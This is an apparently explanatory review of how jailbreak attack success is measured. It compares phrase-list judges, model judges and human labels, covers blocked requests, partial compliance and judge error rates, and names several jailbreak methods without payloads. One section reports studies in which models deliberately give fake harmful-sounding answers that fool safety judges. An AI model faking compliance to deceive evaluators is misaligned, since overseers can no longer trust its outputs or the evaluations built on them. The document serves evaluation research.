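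The method is free, gives the same result every time and needs no second model, so Helm and colleagues could apply it to about 215,000 responses. Its weakness is that it counts any response that doesn't match its list of refusals as a successful attack, without comparing the response with the request.

| Response | Verdict of a phrase list |
|---|---|
| Refusal in listed wording | Refusal |
| Refusal in unlisted wording or another language | Success |
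| Condemnation of the request with no listed phrase | Success |
| Safer alternative supplied without comment | Success |
| Vague text after a refusal in the hidden reasoning | Success |
| Incoherent or unrelated text | Success |
| Empty answer or filter error | Success, unless a separate check catches it |
| Full answer with a listed phrase in a disclaimer | Refusal |

How often each kind of response in the table occurs depends on the model, and so does the size of the error. Suppose a list caught every explicit refusal in the data of Li and colleagues and missed every implicit one. For Qwen3-8B, which complied with 63 of the 199 requests that have a verdict, the list would add about 42 false successes and raise the success rate from 32% to 53%. For GPT-5.3, it would add three or four and raise the rate from 12% to 14%. The gap between the two models would grow from 20 points to 39, even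 though neither model's behavior had changed.

An outdated list of refusal phrases can even reverse the ranking of two models. A list made up only of apologies would catch nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals and give it an attack success rate of about 26%, close to its true 22%. The same list would miss 96% of GPT-5.3's refusals and give that model a rate of about 96%, although it complies less often than GPT-4o. Lists in use also contain phrases such as "I cannot", so none is that crude. But the rule most researchers copy dates from 2023, and a list based on one generation of models can fail on the next.

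Nguyen and colleagues found that rare-language attacks had a success rate of 96.0% under phrase matching and 2.7% under the grading model. Much of this gap probably arises because phrase matching does not compare the response with the request, so it counts a mere translation of the request as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. Phrase matching can also undercount successes. On Vicuna, an attack that puts examples of harmful answers before the request scored 40% under the phrase list and 44% under the grading model, and an attack using persuasion scored 92% and 100%. The score from a phrase list is therefore not even an upper limit on the success rate.

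Repeated attempts make phrase matching more likely to count a refusal as a success. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 bare requests to Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model, 100 times. With one answer per request, all three judges had recorded no successes. With 100 answers, phrase matching gave 100%, a trained classifier 80% and the grading model 50%. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%, and some of the answers that had passed the phrase list were incoherent text containing words from the request. If only 5% of a model's refusals escape the list, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one in 100 escapes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Phrase matching could therefore give a figure near 100% even for a model that never complied, though the lower figures suggest that this one sometimes did.

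Even with the same judge, changing how attempts are allocated can reverse a ranking. Under the grading model, an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction scored 32% on Vicuna with one answer per request, while an attack that rewords the request over several rounds scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed the fiction attack five answers and the rewording attack only one search, so that each had at most five candidate answers. The fiction attack then scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. Because the rewording attack had fewer starting points as well as fewer answers, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

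### Judges that disagree about answers but rank models alike

Phrase matching and model judges disagree about many individual answers. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a framework for combining attacks, defenses and judges, and used it to test 49 models with 19 attacks. They compared a phrase-matching judge with three model judges (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B). The phrase-matching judge gave higher success rates in every harm category and for every attack and defense.

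They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at its usual rate but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.071 to 0.126 between phrase matching and the model judges. Shen and colleagues describe the agreement among the model judges as moderate.

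Despite figures that low, the results of Helm and colleagues suggest that phrase matching can still be useful for comparing models. They sent the same 2,622 prompts, most of them the last message of a multi-turn attack, to models from 24 providers, and had complete data for 79 models. On a sample of 493 prompts, they also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each response gave substantive help with the harmful request, collecting 38,947 verdicts. The average success rate was 51.3% under phrase matching and 22.6% under GPT-4o-mini, but the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical rankings).

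Kappa can be near zero while the rank correlation is near 0.9, because kappa compares verdicts on single answers and the correlation compares averages over hundreds of answers per model. Kappa also falls when one judge is more lenient than the other. Given the two average rates that Helm and colleagues found, kappa could not exceed 0.43 even if phrase matching flagged every answer that GPT-4o-mini flagged. Shen and colleagues counted a success under a model judge only if the judge gave the highest score on its scale, which lowers that judge's success rate and probably explains part of their low kappa.

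The errors in the study by Helm and colleagues also ran mostly in one direction. The absolute difference between the two judges' rates for each model averaged 28.8 points, almost exactly the gap between the two overall averages, so phrase matching must have given the higher rate for nearly every model. Inflation that affects all models raises their rates but leaves much of their ranking in place.

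The same pattern appears in the data of Nguyen and colleagues, whose phrase list ranked attacks so badly. Averaging their eight attacks for each target gives these success rates, in percent:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 44.8 | 73.5 | 86.8 |
| Trained classifier | 14.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Grading model | 10.0 | 23.3 | 47.3 |

The models rank in the same order under all three judges, but the gaps between them depend on the judge. Qwen3 is 29 points above Llama 2 by phrase matching and 3 points above by the trained classifier.

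### When a preserved order is enough

If a ranking of target models holds up when the judge changes, it can support the claim that one model is more exposed than another, but only if the two models are well separated. A Spearman correlation of 0.87 implies that the two judges order about one pair of models in six differently, if success rates are roughly normally distributed across models. Most of those pairs will be close together, but a transfer table often compares a handful of models of similar strength. Helm and colleagues had 79 models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to large commercial systems, and a spread that wide makes a high correlation easier to reach.

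The ranking of models must also hold for the attack in question. Transfer claims usually concern a single attack, and averages over many attacks can hide errors that affect it. For the nested-fiction attack, phrase matching gave a higher success rate on Vicuna than on Qwen3 (78% to 72%), while the grading model gave a higher rate on Qwen3 (50% to 32%).

Claiming that one attack transfers better than another requires a ranking of attacks that stays the same when the judge changes. A stable ranking of models is no evidence of this, because changing the attack alters the form of the answer far more than changing the model does. An attack can draw out a translation, a story or a coded message, none of which is likely to contain a stock refusal. When the judge changed, the rare-language attack fell from first place to last, even though the ranking of the three models tested stayed the same.

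A stable order also doesn't support claims about the size of the effect. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 30% of requests on the source and 15% on the target, and phrase matching adds 30 percentage points to both. The measured rates are 60% and 45%. The order and the difference are still correct, but the share of success that seems to carry over rises from half to three quarters. Even the claim that the attack works on the target at all fails if the inflation accounts for the whole measured rate.

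In their main experiment, Helm and colleagues tested whether a defense tuned on one model, a sample refusal placed before the user's prompt, also protects other models. Judged by phrase matching, borrowing the defense from a model that behaves similarly cut the attack success rate by 32.7 points, against 28.6 points for borrowing from a model by the same provider. Judged by GPT-4o-mini, the cuts were 22.1 and 21.2 points. The advantage of choosing by behavior thus fell from 4.1 points to 0.9, though it remained statistically significant. Phrase matching may have favored the defense, since the researchers had chosen the sample refusals partly because they matched the phrase list, and a model that imitates a sample will tend to use wording that matches too.

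### Blocked requests

Helm and colleagues count a provider's block, or an empty answer, as a refusal. Li and colleagues put blocks in a separate category, because a block leaves no wording to analyze. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the claim concerns the model or the deployed system, meaning the model plus its filters, its system message and anything else the operator has added.

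For a claim about the deployed system, a blocked request is a failed attack, whichever component stopped it, because the attacker received nothing. The attack success rate should therefore include blocked requests in the denominator. The attacker may try again, since Sabbaghi and colleagues found that some filters block a prompt on one occasion and pass it on another.

When a filter blocks a request or an answer, the result is missing data about the model's own behavior. The model never received a request that was blocked, and it may well have complied if only its answer was blocked. Dropping blocked requests from the count does not solve the problem, because filters probably stop the most blatant requests, which a model might refuse more often than the rest.

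Li and colleagues' data show how much the choice of how to count filter blocks can matter. Filters blocked 58 of the 3,200 requests, and 38 of those blocks fell on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, with 19 each out of 200 requests. The open-weight models had none. Gemini complied with 69 requests, which is 34.5% of all 200 but 38.5% of the 179 responses that received a verdict. Its rate would be 44% if it had complied with every request the filter blocked. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode had no blocks, so its rate is 38% either way. It looks more compliant than Gemini if blocks count as refusals, and slightly less compliant if they are excluded. Gemini's half-point lead in the second case is noise, but the blocks leave its rate uncertain by almost ten points, which is more than the gap between many neighboring models.

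The judge model sometimes refuses too. GPT-5.5 declined to classify 17 of the 3,200 responses, and Li and colleagues excluded them. No system had more than three exclusions, so they could change a system's rate by at most 1.5 points. A judge that declined more often would be a serious problem, because it is most likely to refuse to classify the most harmful answers, where the attack worked best.

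Transfer experiments are especially prone to this confusion because the source is usually an open-weight model with no filter, while the target is often a commercial service. A drop in success from source to target therefore combines the target model's resistance with the operator's filtering. Helm and colleagues recorded a success rate of zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but its responses were mostly minimal content-filter blocks. That zero is good evidence that the attacks failed on the service but weak evidence of how the model itself would have answered. Elsewhere in the study, they excluded cases in which a defense appeared to cut a model's success rate from above 30% to exactly zero, because they took this as a sign of filtering by the provider.

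Filters are only one part of the deployed system. Shen and colleagues found that adding defenses cut attack success rates by about a third to a half on the same models. Helm and colleagues tested one open-weight model, Gemma-3-4B, with 100 system messages of the kind that real services use, and attack success rates ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Some of those messages set a persona or an output format, which can change the wording of refusals as well as their frequency, so phrase matching may account for part of the spread.

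A transfer table can support claims about both the service and the model if it gives, for each target, separate counts of requests that the model answered, the model declined, a filter blocked, came back empty, or the judge did not classify. Readers can then add the blocks to the refusals to evaluate the service. To evaluate the model, they can compute the lowest and highest attack success rates that the missing answers allow and check whether the order of two targets stays the same across that range.

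## Partial compliance and useless answers

A judge that recognizes every refusal can still count either all other answers as successful attacks or only those that deliver the requested content. The share of answers that are not refusals is the non-refusal rate, and the share that deliver the requested content is the compliance rate. Researchers publish both as the attack success rate.

The non-refusal rate can be much higher than the rate of successful jailbreaks. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on human-labeled data that included 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, under eight kinds of attack. The people who assembled those answers left out all explicit refusals, so the non-refusal rate is 100% by construction, but their labels mark 73 of the answers (22%) as successful jailbreaks.

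### What lies between refusing and complying

Partial compliance is an answer that gives some of the requested content but omits, generalizes or hedges the rest. An evasion is an answer that neither openly refuses nor gives any of the requested content. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how 480 people reacted to different ways of declining a request. It instead defines partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete, with no statement of refusal. The paper treats this as a kind of refusal, since the response should contain nothing a person could act on.

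Suppose someone asks a model how to carry out a particular fraud. An answer that explains what the fraud is and why people commit it fits Zheng and colleagues' definition exactly, but it is still an evasion because it contains no part of the method requested.

When an answer gives the opening steps and then stops, a judge can't tell whether the model withheld the rest or reached its length limit. What the attacker gains depends on where the answer stopped.

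A story in which a character explains a working method is full compliance, because the attacker can use the method. A judge that looks at the form may still classify it as an evasion.

A confident, detailed answer that is wrong is harder to classify. It is neither vague nor incomplete, so it does not fit the definition of partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues' definition of full compliance requires specific, actionable information but does not mention whether that information must be true. A scale from refusal to full compliance measures how much the model provides, not whether the content is correct.

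Researchers also disagree about whether partial compliance counts as refusal or compliance. Zheng and colleagues group it with refusals, Li and colleagues counted it as compliance in their study of refusal styles, and Mu counted answers that annotators had called "partially successful" as successes. The choice made little difference to Li and colleagues' results, because partial compliance was rare in the answers to bare requests. It can matter much more under attack, where a judge placed 311 of the 900 answers in one set, described below, between refusal and compliance.

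### Where to cut a graded score

Many judges give each answer a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. The researcher then picks a threshold and counts scores above it as successes. In an invented example, model C half-complies with 60 of 100 requests and refuses the rest, while model D fully complies with 30 and refuses the rest. The judge gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for half an answer and 1 for a full one.

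| How success is counted | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.25 | 60% | 30% |
| Score above 0.5 | 0% | 30% |
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.30 |

C is twice as exposed as D, not exposed at all, or equally exposed, depending on the row. The right row depends on how useful a partial answer is to an attacker. C is the more dangerous model if an attacker can assemble a method from several incomplete answers, but only D is dangerous if an incomplete method is useless.

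Thresholds in use tend to be lenient. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which 0.25 means minimally actionable and 0.5 partially actionable, and counts any score above 0.25 as a success. JADES, a judge that splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each part, has the same published threshold for a yes-or-no verdict. Either threshold would put C ahead of D.

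Wu and colleagues varied their threshold and found good agreement with human labels at values from 0.05 to 0.75. However, they had removed the answers that annotators called partial, which are the ones a threshold has to divide, so the test gives little evidence about a model like C.

Recomputing the comparison at several thresholds is a more direct check and requires no new answers. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for complete and incomplete versions of prompts. Raising the threshold lowered the number of jailbreaks, but the gap between the two versions stayed at around 10%. A stable gap supports the claim that one condition is more dangerous, but not a claim about how many times more dangerous it is.

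### Eight judges on the same answers

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, measured how much replacing only the judge changes each rate. The experiment started with 100 harmful requests that the models refused when asked directly. Combining each request with nine published kinds of attack gave 900 prompts. Set A contains the responses of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, to all 900 prompts, and set B contains those of Gemma-3-12B, a 2025 model. Set C contains Qwen's responses to attacks built on 100 other requests, and set D contains the responses of Phi-4-mini, another small model, to the original prompts.

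Eight models from five organizations then judged the same frozen answers. Each received the bare request, the attack prompt and the answer, was told to judge substance rather than form, and replied with one of four words: refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi did not claim to know the correct labels, and compared the other judges against the majority of three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the results in percent.

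| Judge | Compliance, set A | Compliance, set B | Non-refusal, set A | Non-refusal, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 52.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2 | 7.4 | 54.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9 | 14.2 | 52.0 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 17.9 | 58.9 | 35.1 |
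| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 34.3 |

On set A, the compliance rate ranges from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the non-refusal rate from 38.4% to 61.4%. The ranges are nearly equal in width, at 23.8 and 23.0 percentage points, but the highest compliance rate is almost 25 times the lowest, compared with 1.6 times for the non-refusal rate. A reader who saw only Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate would conclude that the attacks had failed.

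The three smallest judges labeled compliant answers as evasive, the neighboring category. Of the 152 answers in set A that the reference called compliant, Gemma-2-9B labeled 14 compliant, 137 evasive and one a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B labeled no answer in set B compliant, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the set. That agreement means little, because a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%. The shift from compliant to evasive also appeared on sets C and D. Mistral-7B, a small judge from a fourth developer, labeled only 2 of the 152 compliant answers in set A as compliant, and none of the 128 in set B.

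Bin Safi's explanation is that small judges react to the form of an answer. The rubric describes evasion as deflecting into fiction, role play or an educational overview without harmful detail, and several attacks ask for the harmful detail in exactly those forms. Set A had 26 compliant answers in a fictional frame, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B recognized none of them. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B recognized only 2, although it recognized 40 of the 45 that came from rephrasing the request in the past tense. Using it as the judge would therefore make the fictional attack look nearly harmless while only slightly lowering the measured success of the past-tense attack. The explanation fits the data, but testing it would require changing the judges' instructions, which Bin Safi did not do. Size alone is not the cause, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the larger gpt-oss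 model on both sets.

Without the three small judges, the highest compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest on each of the four sets. The non-refusal rates still differed by 10.5 to 22.3 points.

The choice of rate also changes how target models compare. The reference judge's non-refusal rate is almost twice as high for Qwen2.5-7B as for Gemma-3-12B (52.0% to 28.4%), but its compliance rates for the two are close (16.9% to 14.2%). The choice of rate can change an attack's measured success even more. On set A, the judge counted 99 of the 100 answers to encoded or scrambled requests as non-refusals and none as compliance, since the model usually garbled the request or drifted away from it.

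### Rulings, human readers and a free check

People who write a rubric keep making decisions after labeling begins. Bin Safi tracked three such decisions on Claude Opus 5's labels for set A. Some answers addressed the protective opposite of the request, such as how to protect card data when the request was how to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. A rule for empty answers whose hidden reasoning contained a refusal lowered it by 0.8 points, and reconciling labels from three separate sessions raised it by 8.2. Together, the three decisions raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%.

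The rulings affected only the line between refusal and evasion, so they would barely change the results of a study that reports compliance. The compliance rate is less affected by this kind of revision but less reliable when the judge is a small model. The reconciliation was not fully blind, because Bin Safi had already disclosed which way the earlier labels leaned.

The source of the requests mattered about as much. Under the reference judge, set A's non-refusal rate was 58.1% for requests from one public list and 42.8% for requests from another. Adjusting for the kinds of harm on each list cut the difference to 11.4 points, and the interval included zero.

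Four volunteers who did not know the purpose of the study also read samples of the answers, 99 from set A and 89 from set B. They were asked only whether the model gave the person what was requested, and they chose from six categories, including one for answers that sidestep the request. Weighted to represent the full sets, the compliance rate based on their labels was 27.1% on set A and 28.2% on set B, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% based on the reference judge's labels for the same items. The volunteers agreed with only 48.7% of the reference judge's evasive labels on set A and 42.5% on set B.

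This suggests that the judges with the highest compliance rates were closer to human opinion, but the evidence is weak. After weighting, the samples have effective sizes of only about 59 and 33 answers, and the interval for set B runs from 18.8% to 40.8%. The volunteers also had a more lenient standard, since they were to count content that was brief or common knowledge, whereas the machine judges had to look for specific, actionable detail. Pairs of volunteers agreed well on the shared items (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 on set A and 0.70 on set B), so their disagreement with the machine judges is probably not just due to careless reading.

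Bin Safi proposes a check that needs no human labels, which is to print how many answers each judge put in each category. Llama-3.1-8B's counts for set B, 720 refusals, 180 evasions and no compliance, are a warning in themselves. With several judges, the check becomes a rule:

1. Leave out any judge that agrees with the reference no more often than a judge that always gave the reference's commonest label.
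2. Look only at categories to which some remaining judge assigns at least 10% of the answers.
3. Flag a judge if it uses such a category at most a third as often as the second-heaviest user of it.

The rule flagged the small judges on sets A, B and C. On set D it flagged no judge, because none labelled more than 8.6% of the answers compliant, although the small judges again missed most of the compliant ones. The rule catches a judge that almost never uses a category, but a judge that misses half of the successes can pass. On set B, Llama-3.3-70B passed with 67 compliance labels, above the cut-off of about 55, but it found only 60 of the 128 answers that the reference labelled compliant.

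The only judges Bin Safi tested were general-purpose models that reply with one word. Results may differ with a classifier trained for the task, a rubric with no evasion category, or a judge that reasons in writing before its verdict.

### Why usefulness became part of the criterion

The compliance rate gained ground in automatic judging because non-refusal had produced some implausible results. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, took up a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When they repeated the attack, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that first decides whether the model refused and then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

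score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A willing answer that is fully convincing but only half specific scores 0.75.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and several older judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. Matching refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching tended to rank attacks higher when people ranked them lower (a Spearman correlation of −0.39). StrongREJECT's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.85.

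Souly and colleagues explained this mismatch by proposing that attacks which overcome refusal tend to damage the answer. They tested this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Since Dolphin would answer without an attack, any fall in its scores had to come from reduced ability. The attacks that did most to stop safety-trained models from refusing tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. The same attacks also lowered GPT-4o's results on ordinary multiple-choice questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the effect matters for any transfer table, because counting non-refusals as successes favors attacks that make the answers worse.

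StrongREJECT still relies on a model's opinion of whether an answer is good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided that by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, through instructions or fine-tuning, then jailbroke them and marked the results. Their measure compares the accuracy of the jailbroken model, over the questions it did not refuse, with the accuracy of the original model:

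jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

If a model solves 90% of the problems normally and 45% of those it answers under attack, the tax, or relative loss of accuracy, is 50%. Attacks that overcame refusal at similar rates differed greatly in tax, and so in how useful their answers were. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers reduced accuracy only slightly, while the conversational attack PAIR reduced it by up to 91% on school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. School mathematics is a stand-in for harmful tasks, and nobody knows whether harmful instructions degrade at the same rate.

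### Answers that are false on purpose

The drop in accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured is a side effect of the attack. A model may also give a false answer deliberately. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving an answer that sounds harmful but would not work. Many models often chose to pretend. In one example, QwQ-32B described how to synthesize two chemicals that do not exist.

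The preference followed no clear pattern. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never pretended. In the Gemini family, the share of fake answers rose with model size and generation. Panfilov and colleagues tested preference training, reasoning before answering and a general tendency to lie as possible causes, and found no significant relationship with any of them.

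They then instructed the models to fake their answers and gave the results to eight established judges, including StrongREJECT. Fake answers fooled all eight, and more capable models wrote better fakes. StrongREJECT is vulnerable because it scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a good fake is both.

Faked compliance could distort comparisons between target models. If a judge counts every fake as a success, a model that fakes compliance will seem more vulnerable than one that refuses, though neither has provided harmful information. The size of this distortion in ordinary transfer tests is unknown, because Panfilov and colleagues either offered the models the option of faking or told them to do it. They cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of answers that only appeared to comply, but these are anecdotes and don't include a rate.

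Source models can mislead in the same way. Panfilov and colleagues ran a suffix search against Qwen3-32B after instructing it to fake harmful answers. The search quickly found suffixes that produced answers a standard classifier scored as harmful, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, identified 96% of those answers as fakes. Someone who tuned an attack on such a source would record a high success rate there. If the attack then failed on a target that doesn't fake, they could mistake the failure for resistance in the target, even though the attack had never extracted real answers from the source.

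To catch false answers, Wu and colleagues used a judge that splits an answer into steps, looks up each step on the web, tests whether the steps are in a workable order, and scores the whole. On 154 answers that models had deliberately faked, other judging methods counted 57% to 96% as successes, with StrongREJECT the highest. The checking judge still counted 42%. This fell to 18% with a different search service and GLM-5 as the underlying model, so the result depends heavily on the model doing the checking.

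They also applied it to answers that existing benchmarks had labeled successful. It rejected 51% of the 51 answers from JailbreakBench, 35% of the 49 from WildGuardMix and 22% of the 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. Nobody independently settled which labels were right where the two sets disagreed. A later audit found that it also made the opposite error of being too lenient, because instructions too vague to follow could pass every check.

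### Whether wrong but willing answers count

The argument for counting useless answers as successful attacks is that the model should have refused and did not. Wu and colleagues concede this for requests where any engagement is unacceptable, such as sexual material involving children, synthesis routes for weapons of mass destruction, or threats against identifiable people. Their own method would understate the risk in these cases. HarmBench's classifier also counts an attempt at the harmful behavior even if the content is wrong. Another reason to count them is that an error may reflect the limits of the target model rather than the attack, in which case a more capable model with the same weakness would answer the same prompt correctly.

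Souly and colleagues, however, want to measure how much an attack increases the potential for misuse, and an incoherent answer doesn't increase it. Counting useless answers as successes also makes incapable models look dangerous. A small model that answers every request wrongly would score 100%, higher than a capable model that gives correct instructions for a third of the requests.

A wrong but willing answer is evidence that an attack gets past the target's safeguards, but not that the attack makes harm possible. A transfer study can support both claims by reporting each target's non-refusal rate and compliance rate, as Bin Safi recommends.

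Deliberate fakes weaken even the claim about safeguards. If the model recognized the request as harmful and chose to mislead the attacker, its training worked, though not as its developer specified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge reading only the final answer can't distinguish deliberate misinformation from an honest mistake. Probes did better, flagging more than 99% of the faked answers from three open-weight models and fewer than 5% of their answers to ordinary questions. But probes did poorly on smaller models and require access to the model's internals. Outside researchers have that access for an open-weight source model but usually not for a commercial target, so they may be able to identify fakes only from the source model.

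## Judge errors that depend on the model being judged

Deliberate fakes fool many judges, but judges also misread ordinary answers. A judge that errs in the same way on every target model shrinks the measured gaps between targets but, sampling noise aside, leaves their order unchanged. Errors that vary with the target can change the order, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### From error rates to a success rate

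A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-successes that it wrongly flags. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of the requests, the judge correctly flags TPR × α of all the answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α) of them. Sampling noise aside, the experiment will report the sum:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

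Chouldechova and colleagues derive this for one answer per request and for a judge whose error rates are the same for all of a given model's answers. They imagine two target models, here called C and D, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's answers. The expected ASR under this judge is 0.46 for C and 0.60 for D.

The judge's error rates follow from these figures. When α is 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. The expected ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for C and 1.20 for D. The table gives the results for 100 answers from each model.

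| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Non-successes flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Wrong verdicts | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model. On C, 12 are missed successes, which lower the ASR, and 8 are false alarms, which raise it. On D, 5 are missed successes and 15 are false alarms. Equal accuracy does not make a comparison fair, because accuracy ignores the direction of mistakes. Equal Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR (1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one), does not make it fair either, since J is 0.6 on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues add that equal AUC is not enough. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well a judge's scores separate successes from failures across all thresholds, but the expected ASR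 still depends on the threshold.

With these error rates, an attack with a true success rate of α has an expected ASR of 0.16 + 0.6α on C and 0.30 + 0.6α on D. An attack would have to succeed on about 73% of requests to C to match the expected ASR of one that succeeds on 50% of requests to D. If an attack never worked on either model, its expected ASR would still be 16% on C and 30% on D, so a table of highly resistant targets can end up ranking them by the judge's false positive rate on each. In a transfer experiment with D as the source and C as the target, an attack that succeeds on 50% of requests to both models would appear to drop from 60% to 46%.

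### An early case and an early choice of judge

Chouldechova and colleagues report a real example from experiments on several Claude models. Both a phrase list and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, for a harmful one. The attack supplied a template of numbered steps for the model to fill in, and Claude 2.1 sometimes promised instructions but copied out the template with its blanks still empty. These answers contained no refusal phrase and were laid out like compliant ones, and GPT-4 gave them 10 out of 10. This rarely happened with other models.

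In one of those experiments, the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply. The success rate for Claude 2.1 under the GPT-4 judge was 14% with one attempt, 64% with ten and 100% with a hundred. The researchers warned that the judge had produced multiple false positives on this model. Claude 2.1 also appeared to be the best protected of the models they tested, and false positives distort the success rate most for such a model because it has few real successes.

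Benchmark builders of the time checked their judges against human labels, but they pooled the results. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defenses, compared six candidate judges on 300 answers, of which 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labeled the jailbreak answers, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the truth.

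| Judge | Agreement with experts | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 56.0% | 90.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 39.1% | 9.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 87.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 90.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 94.5% | 11.6% |

Chao and colleagues found Llama-3-70B an effective judge with a prompt written for it. It often refused to grade with GPT-4's prompt, and the smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new one. Llama-3-70B was a sensible choice on these figures, but each judge has only one pair of error rates across all answers, and an overall FPR of 11.6% could mean 2% on one target model and 25% on another. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies rarely assess judges separately for each target, and they recommend reporting error rates by target and by attack.

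Judge error may also vary with the target in other ways. HarmBench reports that measured success rates fall as the target writes more tokens, plausibly because the judge's error rate changes with length. A judge may also favor answers written by its own model family. The choice of attack also affects judge error. Gibberish suffixes can push a target into rambling, invented answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. In one study, the judge flagged answers as harmful when they consisted only of an unknown-word or end-of-text token, until the researchers filtered them out.

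### Apologies and warnings around a harmful answer

A judge's errors vary with the target model if the judge reacts to stylistic features that only some models have. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested for this with 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models that gave yes-or-no verdicts based on a short written rubric.

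Gao then added one sentence of apology and refusal to the start of each answer that a judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The last column of the table gives the share of these verdicts that changed from harmful to harmless. Gao reports each judge's TPR, precision (the share of its flags that are right) and accuracy. These figures imply that people had labeled 270 answers harmful and 326 harmless, which gives the other two columns.

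| Judge | TPR | FPR | Success rate on the 596 answers | Verdicts flipped by one refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 36% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1% | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 3% | 87.5% |
| Human majority | | | 45% | |

The success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The low rates fit the tendency of small judges, described above, to label compliance as evasion. They may also be partly due to Gao's rubric, which Gao did not tune. The flip rates for the two Qwen judges come from only 47 and 16 answers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, a single refusal sentence clearly changes the verdicts of all three general-purpose models and has little effect on the classifier's.

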